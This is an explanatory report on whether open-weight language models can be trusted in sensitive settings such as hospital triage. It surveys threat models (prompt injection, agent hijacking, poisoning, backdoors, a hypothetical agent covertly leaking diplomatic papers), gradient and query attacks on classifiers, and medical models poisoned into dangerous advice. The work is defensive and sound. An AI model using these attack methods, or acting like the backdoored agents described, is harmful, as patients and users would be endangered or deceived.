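# Security assurance of open-weight language models in sensitive applications

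## What open weights and undisclosed training data mean for a sensitive use

An open-weight model is a language model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine the model's output. Hospitals, banks and ministries may want such a model because they can run it on their own machines and keep patient files or case records away from an outside supplier. But most developers who publish weights do not disclose the training data, and an attacker can download the same weights the hospital uses. Whether evidence can justify trusting such a model with sensitive work is a question of security assurance. Security assurance is justified confidence, based on stated claims and evidence, that a system meets its security requirements in a given use.

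In October 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) confirmed to Politico that they were testing open-weight models from China. Stanciuc (2026), relaying the Politico report in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, writes that the JRC runs the models on its own secure computers as part of a wider study that also covers leading American and European systems. The JRC did not need special access or licences from the Chinese developers, so it did not ask for them. ENISA did depend on the developers of closed models for access, and they granted it access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Arise TV's *EU Cybersecurity Agency Gains Access To Anthropic And OpenAI Models*.

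The trial is modest, with ENISA testing "a couple" of Chinese models. The European Commission does not plan to use the models in its daily work, and one of its officials told Politico that safety and security are not the main focus of the JRC's tests. The two bodies are also building a platform, due by the end of 2026, where energy, finance and health organisations can try AI tools on mock networks. The Commission expects a separate EU evaluation capacity to start work in 2027.

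Running a model on one's own hardware avoids sharing data with the developer, which matters in health care and finance, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA pointed out in its 2024 report on open weights. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that deployments in an environment the customer controls or audits are common in those sectors and in government. Local hosting also lets customers know which model they are using, an advantage buyers tend to overlook. A hospital with the file on its own disk at least knows that the model it tested in March is the one it is using in June, while a customer who reaches a model through a reseller cannot verify which model is answering without extra mechanisms.

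A model's behaviour comes with its weights, so changing the host does not by itself change the behaviour. In *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) tested models offered by European companies with questions on subjects sensitive in Beijing, and collected more than 4,400 answers in French, English and Chinese. GLM, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu that the French company Mistral also offers, gave propaganda or a refusal in 64% of its answers in Chinese and 47% in English. One commentator classified the answers, and a bad answer about Tiananmen does not amount to a security failure in a setting such as a hospital. But the figures show that a European host had not removed a behaviour that came with the model. Removing it may be hard. Lingua Sinica, a publication of the China Media Project, reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the embedded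 "information guidance".

### How training puts behaviour into the weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer feeds it a huge body of text (trillions of tokens for a large model), and a training program compares each prediction with the actual next token. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a p of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a p of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then calculates the gradient, which shows the direction to change each weight to lower the penalty. It adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions before moving to the next batch of text.

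During training, each document changes the model's weights slightly, and nobody writes rules into the model. The finished weights contain no record of which document caused which change.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, first with examples of instructions and good answers, then often with human preferences between answers or with automatic rewards. A hospital can also fine-tune a model on its own notes at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining, but this is unlikely to replace what the model already knows. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that developers find it difficult to remove or substantially change that knowledge afterwards.

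Many sensitive uses need only a category, such as urgent or routine, suspicious or ordinary, eligible or not. A language model can serve as a classifier in two ways. Staff can write an instruction that names the categories and compare the probabilities the model gives to each name. Or engineers can replace the model's last layer, which scores every token, with a small layer that scores each category, and fine-tune the result on expert-labelled examples.

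The decision depends on comparing scores. Suppose a triage model gives a patient's message a score of 1.2 for "urgent" and 1.0 for "routine". The usual conversion, e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^1.0), gives "urgent" a probability of about 0.55, so the message goes to the top of the queue. If the patient words the same complaint differently and the "urgent" score falls by 0.3, the probability drops to about 0.48 and the message goes to the bottom. This is a misclassification, the assignment of an input to the wrong category. If an attacker chose the wording to cause it, the message is an adversarial input.

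### Three things a developer can publish

Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, divide a model's transparency into weights, data and pipeline, each of which a developer can publish or withhold. Open data covers every stage of training, from pretraining text to preference comparisons, and includes any text that another model generated. The data counts as open if the developer publishes a large portion of it, or a list of web addresses from which outsiders can largely rebuild the collection, though the pages at those addresses can change or vanish. An open pipeline requires at least documentation and the code for processing the data and for training, evaluating and running the model. The examples in the table are from the same paper and describe the situation as of October 2026.

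| What the developer publishes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing; access only through a service | OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini 3 |
| Weights only | DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, Meta's Llama 4, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Large 3 |
| Weights and pipeline | ALIA (Spain) |
| Weights and data | Zyphra's Zamba2, SEA-LION v1 (Singapore) |
| Weights, data and pipeline (fully transparent) | Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland), Lucie-7B (France), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 |

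The distinction between transparent and undisclosed training data is not always clear. Nemotron 3 counts as fully transparent, although NVIDIA lacks the right to redistribute some of the data. Other models generated much of its mathematics and coding training data, and how those models acquired their behavior may be unknown.

Most of the well-known downloadable models belong in the second row, and many people, Mendès France among them, call such models "open source". In software, the term means that the source code, which programmers write and a machine turns into the program, is available. Weights are closer to the finished program, and the nearest thing to source code is the training data and pipeline. Licences can differ too, since some restrict how users may use or redistribute the model, as NTIA notes. Earlier measurements that Zingg and colleagues review found that most models whose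 developers claim transparency are only open-weight, so a procurement officer who hears that a model is "open" learns very little about whether its training data and pipeline are available.

### What would count as assurance

One definition of *security assurance* in the glossary kept by NIST, the US standards agency, is "grounds for justified confidence" that a security or privacy claim holds or will hold. The glossary describes an *assurance case* as the document that sets out those grounds: one or more claims, the evidence, the argument that leads from evidence to claim, and the assumptions, stated openly so that somebody can check them.

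For the triage model, a claim might be that senders can move an urgent message into the routine queue by rewording it in fewer than one case in a thousand. The evidence would be tests with reworded messages. The argument would have to include reasons to believe that the test messages resemble what real senders, including hostile ones, would write. One assumption would be that the weights on the server are the ones the testers examined, and another that the hospital has not fine-tuned the model since.

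A benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of questions that a model gets right, can be one piece of evidence in such a case but cannot replace it. Under an older definition in the same NIST entry, a security goal is adequately met only if the system performs correctly, is sufficiently protected against accidental errors, and is sufficiently resistant to deliberate attack. A benchmark mainly provides evidence of correct performance. Undisclosed training data makes it weaker evidence even of that, because a buyer cannot check whether the developer trained the model on the test questions.

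If 1,000 messages drawn at random from the hospital's ordinary traffic produce no serious error, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate on such traffic is below about 0.3%. (With no failures in n independent trials, the bound is roughly 3/n.) This bound does not apply to messages from an attacker, who does not choose them at random. And if the model contains a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input called the trigger is present, 1,000 messages without the trigger will give the same result as they would from a clean model.

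A developer may say that it trained a model safely and removed harmful data. This may be true, but without evidence that an outsider can examine, the hospital has only the developer's reputation to rely on.

The evidence comes from evaluations, red-teaming and audits, terms that people often use loosely. An evaluation runs a model through a stated procedure and scores the outputs, so that others can repeat the measurement. Red-teaming means attacking the system as an adversary would, changing tactics in response to what works. A successful attack is solid evidence of a weakness, but a failed one is only as informative as the attackers' skill, time and access allow. An audit is an examination of a model, its data or its records by someone other than the team that built it. Auditors may run evaluations or hire a red team, but an audit is distinguished by the auditor's independence and right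 to see material that users normally can't. If a model's training data is undisclosed, much of that material is missing unless the developer shares its files privately.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. It also warned that the models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

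### Who might attack, and from where

Assurance has to be assurance against somebody. Zingg and colleagues distinguish four adversaries by what each of them can touch.

An inference-time adversary controls only what goes into the finished model. This may be a user who words requests to get around the model's refusals (a jailbreak), or an outsider who places instructions in material that the model will read on someone else's behalf. For example, if a bank lets a model read its mail and prepare payments to suppliers, a fraudster could send an invoice with hidden instructions to use a different account number. When such an attack succeeds against a model that uses tools, it is called agent hijacking. The patient or fraudster who rewords a message to fool a classifier is also an inference-time adversary, because this requires no further access.

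The external poisoner works before training, without access to the developer's systems, by planting material that others will collect. Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change the trained model's behaviour. For example, a seller of a worthless remedy might post invented trial results on health forums, in the hope that a crawler gathers them and a medical model later repeats them to a clinician. This adversary controls only a small fraction of the data and does not know whether or when anyone will collect it. A more direct method is to alter the weights of a respected model and offer the altered copy on a site that looks like the original one. A clinic can detect this by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the one the developer published, but not every clinic will know to do so.

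A single employee of the developer may have access to the data, the training code or the weights. Zingg and colleagues give the example of an engineer who adds poisoned examples so that the model is more likely to write code with security holes. If a ministry uses that model to maintain its benefits system, the holes end up in that system. The attack is harder than it sounds because the insider has to get past colleagues, code review and the tests before release.

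A malicious developer has no such obstacles, because it controls the data, the pipeline and the weights. It aims to produce a model that passes audits but works against its users. For example, an agent that a foreign ministry deploys to sort diplomatic papers might covertly send some of them to the developer. An arrangement like the JRC's helps here, because the agent cannot send papers out of a network with no outward connection. It would not help if the developer had instead trained the model to mark papers on a certain subject as unimportant, since that requires no outward connection.

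NIST's *System Assurance* entry is broad enough to cover all four. It includes confidence that a system is free of exploitable vulnerabilities, whether introduced deliberately or accidentally, at any time in the life cycle. For a downloaded model, most of that life cycle took place before the buyer obtained it.

### What attackers gain and what buyers cannot see

Publishing a model's weights gives every attacker white-box access, which includes the weights, whereas a closed service allows only black-box access, in which attackers can just send inputs and read outputs. With the weights, an attacker can apply the gradient calculation used in training to the model's input and estimate which changes of wording would push the output towards a wrong answer, which greatly reduces guesswork. The attacker can also rehearse on an exact copy as often as their budget allows, without leaving a trace in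 the hospital's logs. White-box attacks can outperform the best black-box ones, according to the studies that Zingg and colleagues review, and some transfer, meaning they also work on models they weren't developed on. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model and keeps its own version secret may therefore still be vulnerable.

Casper and colleagues stress a different risk, tampering. Anyone with a copy of the model can switch off the filters around it or fine-tune away its safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released. This mostly doesn't affect the hospital, because changes to a stranger's private copy don't alter the hospital's copy, and the hospital's own filters stay on as long as its staff keep them on. Tampering reaches the hospital through the supply chain. Open-weight models often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several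 countries, before deployment, and a single actor can add a backdoor at each stage.

Defenders can study the weights too, and much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of language models comes from open-weight ones. But Zingg and colleagues judge that openness currently favours the attacker for jailbreaks and prompt injection, because finding a flaw is much easier than fixing it. Light fine-tuning is an unreliable repair and sometimes only makes the flaw harder to detect, while retraining from scratch is expensive. Their argument is strongest where the attacker runs the model. An organisation that runs its own copy can at least replace it or restrict what it can do. A closed service is not a safe fallback either. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences for hosted models and found that customers cannot, on their own, adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against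 the provider.

Undisclosed training data makes it hard for outsiders to find out why a model behaves as it does. Mendès France also tested Mistral Medium, which Mistral built itself. In 69 of 70 replies to questions in Chinese about the camps in Xinjiang, the model answered "no" or denied that the camps exist. It did so in none of ten replies in French and English, a small but striking comparison. A French company has no obvious reason to want this. The behaviour could come from Chinese web pages in the pretraining text, or from training material that a Chinese model generated, since models that learn from another model's output can inherit its traits. Someone could also have introduced it deliberately. All three explanations fit the results, and without the training data an outsider has little evidence for choosing between them.

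Depending on the explanation, the appropriate response is better filtering, a different source of generated text, or a different supplier. A hospital whose triage model kept ranking one group of patients too low would face the same choice. Even finding and confirming a backdoor would not show who planted it, because an outsider may have poisoned the data before the developer collected it.

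## Text classifiers that change their answer when the wording changes

As a security test, a hospital can check whether a model still puts a message in the right category when the wording changes, without knowing anything about the model's training data. A toy triage classifier shows how a model can fail this test. It starts from a fixed bias of −1.0 and adds a weight for each phrase it recognises: 2.4 for "unresponsive", 0.5 for "not answering" and 0.3 for "since noon". It then converts the total, z, into a probability of "urgent" with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z).

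A daughter writes that her mother has been "unresponsive since noon". The total is −1.0 + 2.4 + 0.3 = 1.7, which gives a probability of about 0.85, so the message goes to the urgent queue. If she writes "not answering since noon", the total is −0.2 and the probability drops to about 0.45, so the message goes to the routine queue. The classifier might have learned to rely on "unresponsive" because clinical staff wrote most of the urgent examples in its training set, and families seldom use that word.

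Someone who wants a particular result can search for wordings that change the classifier's answer. Suppose f is the classifier, x is a message with the correct label y, and f(x) = y. Let S(x) be the set of rewordings that keep the meaning of x. An adversarial example is an x′ in S(x) for which f(x′) ≠ y. Robust accuracy is the share of test messages that the classifier gets right both in their original wording and under every rewording in S(x).

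Testers measure ordinary accuracy on one wording per message. If a ten-word message has five acceptable alternatives for each word, S(x) contains 6^10 wordings, about 60 million, so testers can rarely check them all to measure robust accuracy directly. Instead, they have to find upper and lower bounds. An attack gives an upper bound. If a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 messages right and an attack then flips 380 of those, the attack success rate is 40% and robust accuracy is at most 57%, since a better attack might flip more. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof about the model.

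### What counts as the same message

For images, researchers can define S(x) with a single number, the most that an attacker may change each pixel, and set it too low for a person to see the difference. Text has no equivalent. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) compares attacks on images and text and points out that language is discrete, tied to meaning, and highly sensitive to how the model splits it into tokens. A reader can always see that a word has changed, but whether the meaning has changed is a matter of judgement. Even the toy example is open to dispute, because a nurse who doesn't know that the daughter is at the bedside may think a mother who is "not answering" has just left her phone in another room.

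In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) divide the possible requirements for the new text into four: it should keep the meaning, stay grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, and not look altered. They also note that a change can keep the meaning but not the correct label. For example, changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the sense of a sentence but changes the correct label for a classifier that sorts texts into modern and early modern English.

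Which requirements matter depends on the attacker. A scam email has to read normally because it must fool a person after it gets past the filter. A fraudulent claim can be clumsily worded if a bank's model approves it without human review. An assurance case that claims robustness to rewording therefore has to state the set S(x), and someone should check that real attackers would stay inside it.

### What an attacker gains from the weights

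A language model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that training has adjusted. An attacker with white-box access can calculate the gradient of the loss (the penalty for a wrong answer) with respect to the embedding at each position. If g is the gradient at some position, replacing token a there with token b changes the loss by approximately

ΔL ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g,

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. One forward pass through the model gives the loss and one backward pass gives g at every position. After that, scoring a candidate takes only a little arithmetic, without running the model again.

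In the toy classifier, each phrase's weight acts as a one-number embedding. The loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to the total is p − 1, or −0.155 for the original message. For the swap from "unresponsive" to "not answering", the estimated change in loss is (0.5 − 2.4) × (−0.155), a rise of about 0.29. The loss actually rises by 0.63, from 0.17 to 0.80. The estimate is too low because the loss curves upwards, but it still ranks this swap above any that lowers the total by less. An attacker needs only the ranking, and can run the model on the top few candidates to see which ones work.

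For a message of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about five million possible single-token swaps. The white-box attacker ranks them with one forward and one backward pass, then runs perhaps 50 more forward passes to check the top candidates. A black-box attacker who tried every swap would need five million queries, which would take almost six days at ten a second and fill the hospital's logs.

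In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) applied this estimate to a classifier that read news stories letter by letter. Their search made it misclassify more than 90% of stories, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. At a confidence threshold of 50%, the search changed about 4% of the characters on average. Changing one letter of the word "mood" moved a story about Soweto from world news to science and technology. Human readers' median accuracy on the altered stories fell by less than two percentage points.

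Fooling the classifier by changing whole words was much harder. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to be close in meaning and the same part of speech, they found adversarial examples for only 2% of the film-review sentences that their classifier had got right. The gradient reduces the computation needed for the search, but it can't help when no suitable rewording exists. The same formula also has constructive uses. For instance, *OutFlip* (2021) uses a word-level version, with the same limits on similarity and part of speech, to generate requests that a dialogue system should learn to recognise as outside its range.

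An attacker without the weights can still avoid most of the five million queries. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, which needs only the model's predictions and confidence scores. It ranks the words in a text by deleting each in turn and recording how much the score for the correct label falls. For the most important word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, drops those that are a different part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much, and tries the rest. If none of them flips the label, it keeps the one that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next word.

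The TextFooler attack cut BERT's accuracy on long film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing about 6% of the words. BERT is a Google language model from 2018, and the version attacked has 110 million weights. The attack took an average of 1,134 queries per review for reviews averaging 215 words, and 166 for reviews of about 20 words. That is few enough for a patient attacker to spread the queries over a few weeks.

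Jin and colleagues also attacked a fake-news detector and found it easy to make a real article look fake but much harder to make a fake one look real. A hospital that sorts messages by urgency would likewise want a separate attack success rate for each direction instead of a single overall rate, because putting an urgent message in the routine queue does more harm than the reverse.

### How much of the damage was real

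Many of TextFooler's rewordings changed the meaning of the text, so its results are less alarming than they looked. For example, one changed a film's description from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which a classifier would arguably be right to label negative.

Jin and colleagues had asked judges to compare altered film reviews with the originals, and the judges rated their similarity at 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues thought this question was flawed because people may call two sentences similar just because only a few words differ. They instead asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), TextFooler's rewordings averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". They then kept TextFooler's search but required much closer synonyms, sentences more similar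 to the originals, and no new grammatical errors. With these limits, the judges agreed on average that the meaning had survived, but the attack success rate against BERT fell sharply.

| Task | Original TextFooler | With stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
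| The same question, more varied texts (MultiNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that actually preserve meaning and grammar. This is a fair correction to the earlier figures, but it does not support a hospital's claim that fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeds. Even the lowest success rate in the table is about fifty times that limit. The tests also used only one search method over single-word synonyms and did not include full paraphrases.

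Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, found that people could also produce a substantial number of adversarial examples by replacing words while keeping the meaning. Their examples read no more naturally than those of the best algorithms, but took far less computation to produce. Patients do something similar when they share tips on a forum about which words get a quick reply.

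### When an attack carries over to another model

An attacker who cannot obtain the target's weights can develop an adversarial input on an open-weight model and try it on the target. This works when both models rely on the same cues, which is likely if they share training data or derive from the same model. Otherwise, the attack can fail. Suppose another hospital's classifier has the same bias and weights as the toy classifier, except that "not answering" counts for 1.6. This classifier doesn't share the weakness that the attack relied on, so the reworded message totals 0.9, the probability of "urgent" is 0.71, and the attack fails.

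An attack may also fail on the target model because the target splits text into different tokens, which can change the effect of a carefully chosen string. The target's operator may filter inputs or may have trained the model against similar attacks. An attack that stops changing the text as soon as the label flips leaves little margin, so even a small difference between the models can make it fail.

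In the TextFooler experiments, film reviews reworded to fool one model transferred poorly to others. BERT was 90.2% accurate on rewordings developed against a simple convolutional network (an older design that looks at a few neighbouring words at a time), almost the same as on untouched reviews. Transfer was stronger for sentence pairs, where models' accuracy on adversarial examples developed against other models ranged from 49% to 68%.

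Attacks on modern language models transfer between models more often. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method, uses gradients to choose token swaps in a string that the attacker adds to a prompt. According to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), the resulting prompts sometimes transfer. Zingg and colleagues cite cases where attacks transferred even between unrelated models.

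Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, studied models used as classifiers to grade other models' answers. An attack that didn't require access to the weights succeeded in up to 73.8% of attempts against Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google. Attacks transferred between open models with a success rate of up to 62.6%. The proprietary models were consistently less vulnerable, but secret weights may not be the reason, since these models may also have had more safety training.

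If attacks often fail to transfer between models, a hospital can defend against them by having several different models vote. With a committee of seven, Maloyan reduced the attack success rate from 73.8% to 19.3%. But the theorem behind majority voting assumes that the members make mistakes independently, and open models often seem not to, given a transfer rate of 62.6%. A committee also multiplies the running cost by the number of its members.

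### Language models as classifiers

BERT is old and small, and a hospital today would probably download a larger model. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether size alone helps. They fine-tuned two families of open-weight models, Pythia (7.6 million to about 12 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), as classifiers, using 20,000 labelled examples for each task. The task closest to fraud screening was sorting spam from ordinary email. Even the smallest models reached 98% accuracy on unaltered emails.

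The attacks left each message unchanged and added a short string of tokens at the end (ten for GCG). The result often looks like gibberish, so these attacks don't reword messages the way TextFooler does. But the correct label stays the same (the team checked a sample by hand), and the gibberish matters less for a spam filter because it classifies messages without a person reading them.

Larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. More computing power helped the attacker steadily across models and tasks. A hospital that picks a larger model for its accuracy therefore can't assume that the model is also more robust, and the 98% figure is almost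 no evidence of robustness.

### Auditors that believe a false assurance

An attacker can also leave the material to be classified unchanged and add a false statement about it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) tested this on language models that classify computer code as vulnerable or safe. These models often receive notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it, and the study examined what happens when those notes are wrong.

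The study used pairs of C and C++ functions, each consisting of a version with a known security hole and the version that fixed it. The models audited the same functions under up to six conditions, which differed only in the notes: none, three selections of true notes, a false assurance or a false alarm. The false assurance was a claim that the missing safety check was present in the vulnerable version, and the false alarm was a claim that a check in the repaired version was missing. The code was enough to refute either claim. The study covered 916 pairs, eleven model configurations from four Chinese vendors and 16,572 audits.

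True notes about the relevant operations raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, a difference that could be chance. Replacing them with false assurances cut the share of vulnerable functions that DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found from 75% to 64% (p = 0.012). In later tests, four of seven models lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and they raised deepseek-chat's from 67% to 79%.

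The models' written answers suggest why. When a note falsely said a check was missing, deepseek-chat usually looked for the check, found it, and disputed the note in 80% of its answers. It disputed false assurances in only 28%. Lack of ability doesn't seem to be the main reason, because when asked only to check each claim in a separate run, the model refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The model apparently stops looking when told the work is already done.

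The strength of the study's support for each result depends on when Liu and Gao fixed their hypotheses. Before running the seven later models, they registered one hypothesis, H3, which predicted that false assurances would move verdicts towards their claim more than false alarms would. They measured how far each kind of false note shifted verdicts towards its claim, compared with true notes about the same operations, and subtracted the shift for alarms from the shift for assurances. The difference averaged 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive for six of the seven models. The registration was internal, and nobody outside the team can confirm its date, although the published files include its digital fingerprint.

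They specified three further hypotheses before the test on 300 new pairs, but did not register them. All three concerned false assurances:

- H1 predicted that a separate checking step would help deepseek-chat. In this step the model first compares each note with the code, and the audit then shows which notes the code contradicts. Accuracy rose from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002).
- H1b predicted the same for Alibaba's qwen-plus. Accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant.
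- H2 predicted that false assurances would again lower accuracy compared with true notes. They did so clearly for qwen-plus, by 11 points, but the 6-point drop for deepseek-chat could be chance.

Telling the model to be careful was less reliable. Presenting each assurance as a claim still to be verified raised accuracy by 18 points on the functions where the researchers discovered this approach, but by a non-significant 7 points on new ones. A hospital that tries several warnings in its prompt and keeps the best one should similarly expect a smaller gain on new cases.

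The functions were short, and the models saw each one in isolation. Liu and Gao also wrote the false notes themselves, so the study doesn't show how often real analysers make such mistakes. Still, the result matters for any classifier that reads other people's conclusions along with the raw material. A claims model at an insurer may see a note that "identity has been verified", and unlike the code auditor it may have nothing in front of it that could refute the note. No hidden instruction is necessary, which distinguishes this from agent hijacking. (Altered prompts can mislead medical models too, as the next section describes.)

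### Training against attacks

The usual defence is adversarial training. The developer attacks the model, adds the successful attacks to the training data with their correct labels, retrains the model and repeats the process. This lowers the success rate of attacks like those in the training data but doesn't guarantee robustness, and testers have to measure how well the model resists other attacks.

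Adversarial training produced modest early results. It reduced HotFlip's success rate from 98% to 69%. Training BERT on TextFooler's examples raised its accuracy under attack on short film reviews from 11.5% to 18.7%, but Morris and colleagues found no significant improvement when they repeated this kind of training.

Howe and colleagues got much better results. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5%. One likely reason is that they developed new attacks against the current model in every round, while the BERT experiments added a single batch of old ones.

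The training also took little computation. For the spam classifiers built on Pythia, which was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens, a small amount of training used 0.001% of the computation of pretraining, or about as much as pretraining on three million tokens. An attacker who spent a millionth of the pretraining computation on each email succeeded half the time before this training and less than 10% of the time after it.

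The protection depended heavily on where the attack string appeared in the message. Models trained against strings at the end resisted them there, and the larger ones also resisted strings placed 90% of the way through. No model was reliably protected when the string came at the beginning. An attacker who learns that a hospital trained its model against strings in one position can put the string in another.

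At every model size Howe and colleagues tested, if the defender doubled the computation for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate with less than double the effort. The defender's disadvantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers think that large enough models might eventually favour the defender, though this extrapolates well beyond the sizes they tested.

### Proving that no rewording works

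Certified robustness relies on a proof rather than a search for attacks. A certificate for a message x proves that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in a stated set, including wordings nobody has tried.

Suppose clinicians accept "not responding" (weight 1.2) as a substitute for "unresponsive", and "since midday" (weight 0.1) for "since noon". The toy classifier's lowest possible total is then −1.0 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. This is above zero, which proves that the message stays urgent under every combination. If they also accept "not answering", the lowest total becomes −0.4 and the certificate fails. Since each phrase contributes separately, the hospital needs to check only the lowest-weight option for each one, rather than every combination.

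In a neural network the words interact, and the proof has to bound how far the output can move. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limit both the gradient and how quickly the gradient itself changes, and penalise large values of either during training. For a change δ in the embedding, simplified to one dimension, their guarantee is

F(x′) ≥ F(x) − M|δ| − ½T|δ|²,

where M is the largest possible slope and T the largest possible curvature. (If M really holds everywhere, the first two terms are enough for the guarantee. The benefit of T probably comes from the smoother models that the extra penalty produces.) On a set of questions from Yahoo, they certified correct answers for 90.7% of the test texts, about 23 points more than with a penalty on the slope alone.

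The certificate covers swaps between words whose embeddings are close together, but not paraphrases or added text. Close embeddings are also an imperfect stand-in for having the same meaning, as in the motorbike example. Bouri and colleagues point out that many certified defences depend on the defender knowing the attacker's list of synonyms, which is often unrealistic. Their own method so far covers two older kinds of network, but not the transformers that current language models use.

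Randomised smoothing works with any classifier because it needs only the classifier's answers. It makes many randomly altered copies of a message, classifies each, and returns the most common answer. In symbols, the smoothed classifier g(x) returns the category c with the highest probability P[f(T(x)) = c], where f is the original classifier and T(x) is a random alteration of x. *CluCERT* (2025) adapts this method to large language models by replacing random words with similar ones.

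*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) instead deletes random tokens from each copy of the message. If an attacker has replaced one token and the procedure deletes 90% of tokens, the replaced token disappears from nine copies in ten, and those copies look just like copies of the original. The paper's analysis implies that if the classifier is right on a share μ of the original message's copies, it is still right on a share of at least μ − 1 + 0.9^r after r replacements. With two categories and μ = 0.95, the right answer keeps its majority for up to five replacements, whatever the new tokens are.

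The drawback is that the model has to classify the text from the words that remain. A 20-word triage message would keep two words on average, and few classifiers would be right 95% of the time with so little text. Heavy deletion reduces accuracy much less on long documents, so Huang and colleagues adjust the deletion rate to the length of the text. Compared with earlier methods, this increased the number of texts that a typical certificate covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a 100-token text, an increase of that size amounts to only roughly five more edits, because each further replacement multiplies the number of variants by millions.

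Smoothing also takes a lot of computation, because the hospital can only estimate μ by sampling. With 1,000 copies per message, each message requires 1,000 runs of the model, and the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

Counting edits also ignores meaning. If a classifier marks "patient is breathing" as routine, and the hospital has a certificate for that message against any single edit, the classifier must also mark "patient is not breathing" as routine. The patient would then be put in the wrong queue despite the correct proof. For triage, a small set of substitutions that clinicians have approved is more useful than a large set defined only by the number of edits, even though it excludes most of the changes an attacker could make.

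## Medical models misled by prompts, fine-tuning data and training text

An attacker who changes a medical model's instructions or training can change its advice about every patient, even when doctors ask ordinary questions, whereas rewording a message changes only the result for that message. Researchers have done this with hidden instructions in the prompt, poisoned fine-tuning data and false articles in the pretraining text. In an older experiment, researchers edited medical facts directly in the weights.

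### The same bad advice from a prompt and from fine-tuning

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tried to make models give harmful responses: advising against the COVID-19 vaccine, prescribing ibuprofen together with the blood thinner warfarin (which can cause serious bleeding), and ordering unnecessary ultrasounds, X-rays, CT scans and MRIs. They used 1,200 real discharge notes from an American hospital, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. They attacked two closed models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and several open-weight ones: Llama 2 in three sizes, Llama 3.3 70B, Vicuna 13B and PMC-Llama 13B, which had been adapted to medicine.

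In the prompt attack, the text that an application adds to the user's request before sending it to the model contains a malicious instruction. The user never sees the instruction. Anyone who builds a medical app on another company's model could do this, and deleting the instruction ends the attack because the attack doesn't change the model's weights.

For the fine-tuning attack, the team paired the answers produced by the malicious instruction with the innocent version of the request and trained the models on the pairs. This builds the instruction's effect into the weights, so the model gives the bad advice in reply to an ordinary question. It needs no trigger, unlike the backdoors in the next section. An attacker could offer the altered weights for download. As a control, the team also fine-tuned each model on clean answers.

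| Model and advice | Original | Malicious prompt | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: recommends the vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o: dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o: orders an MRI | 29.9% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 97.0% |
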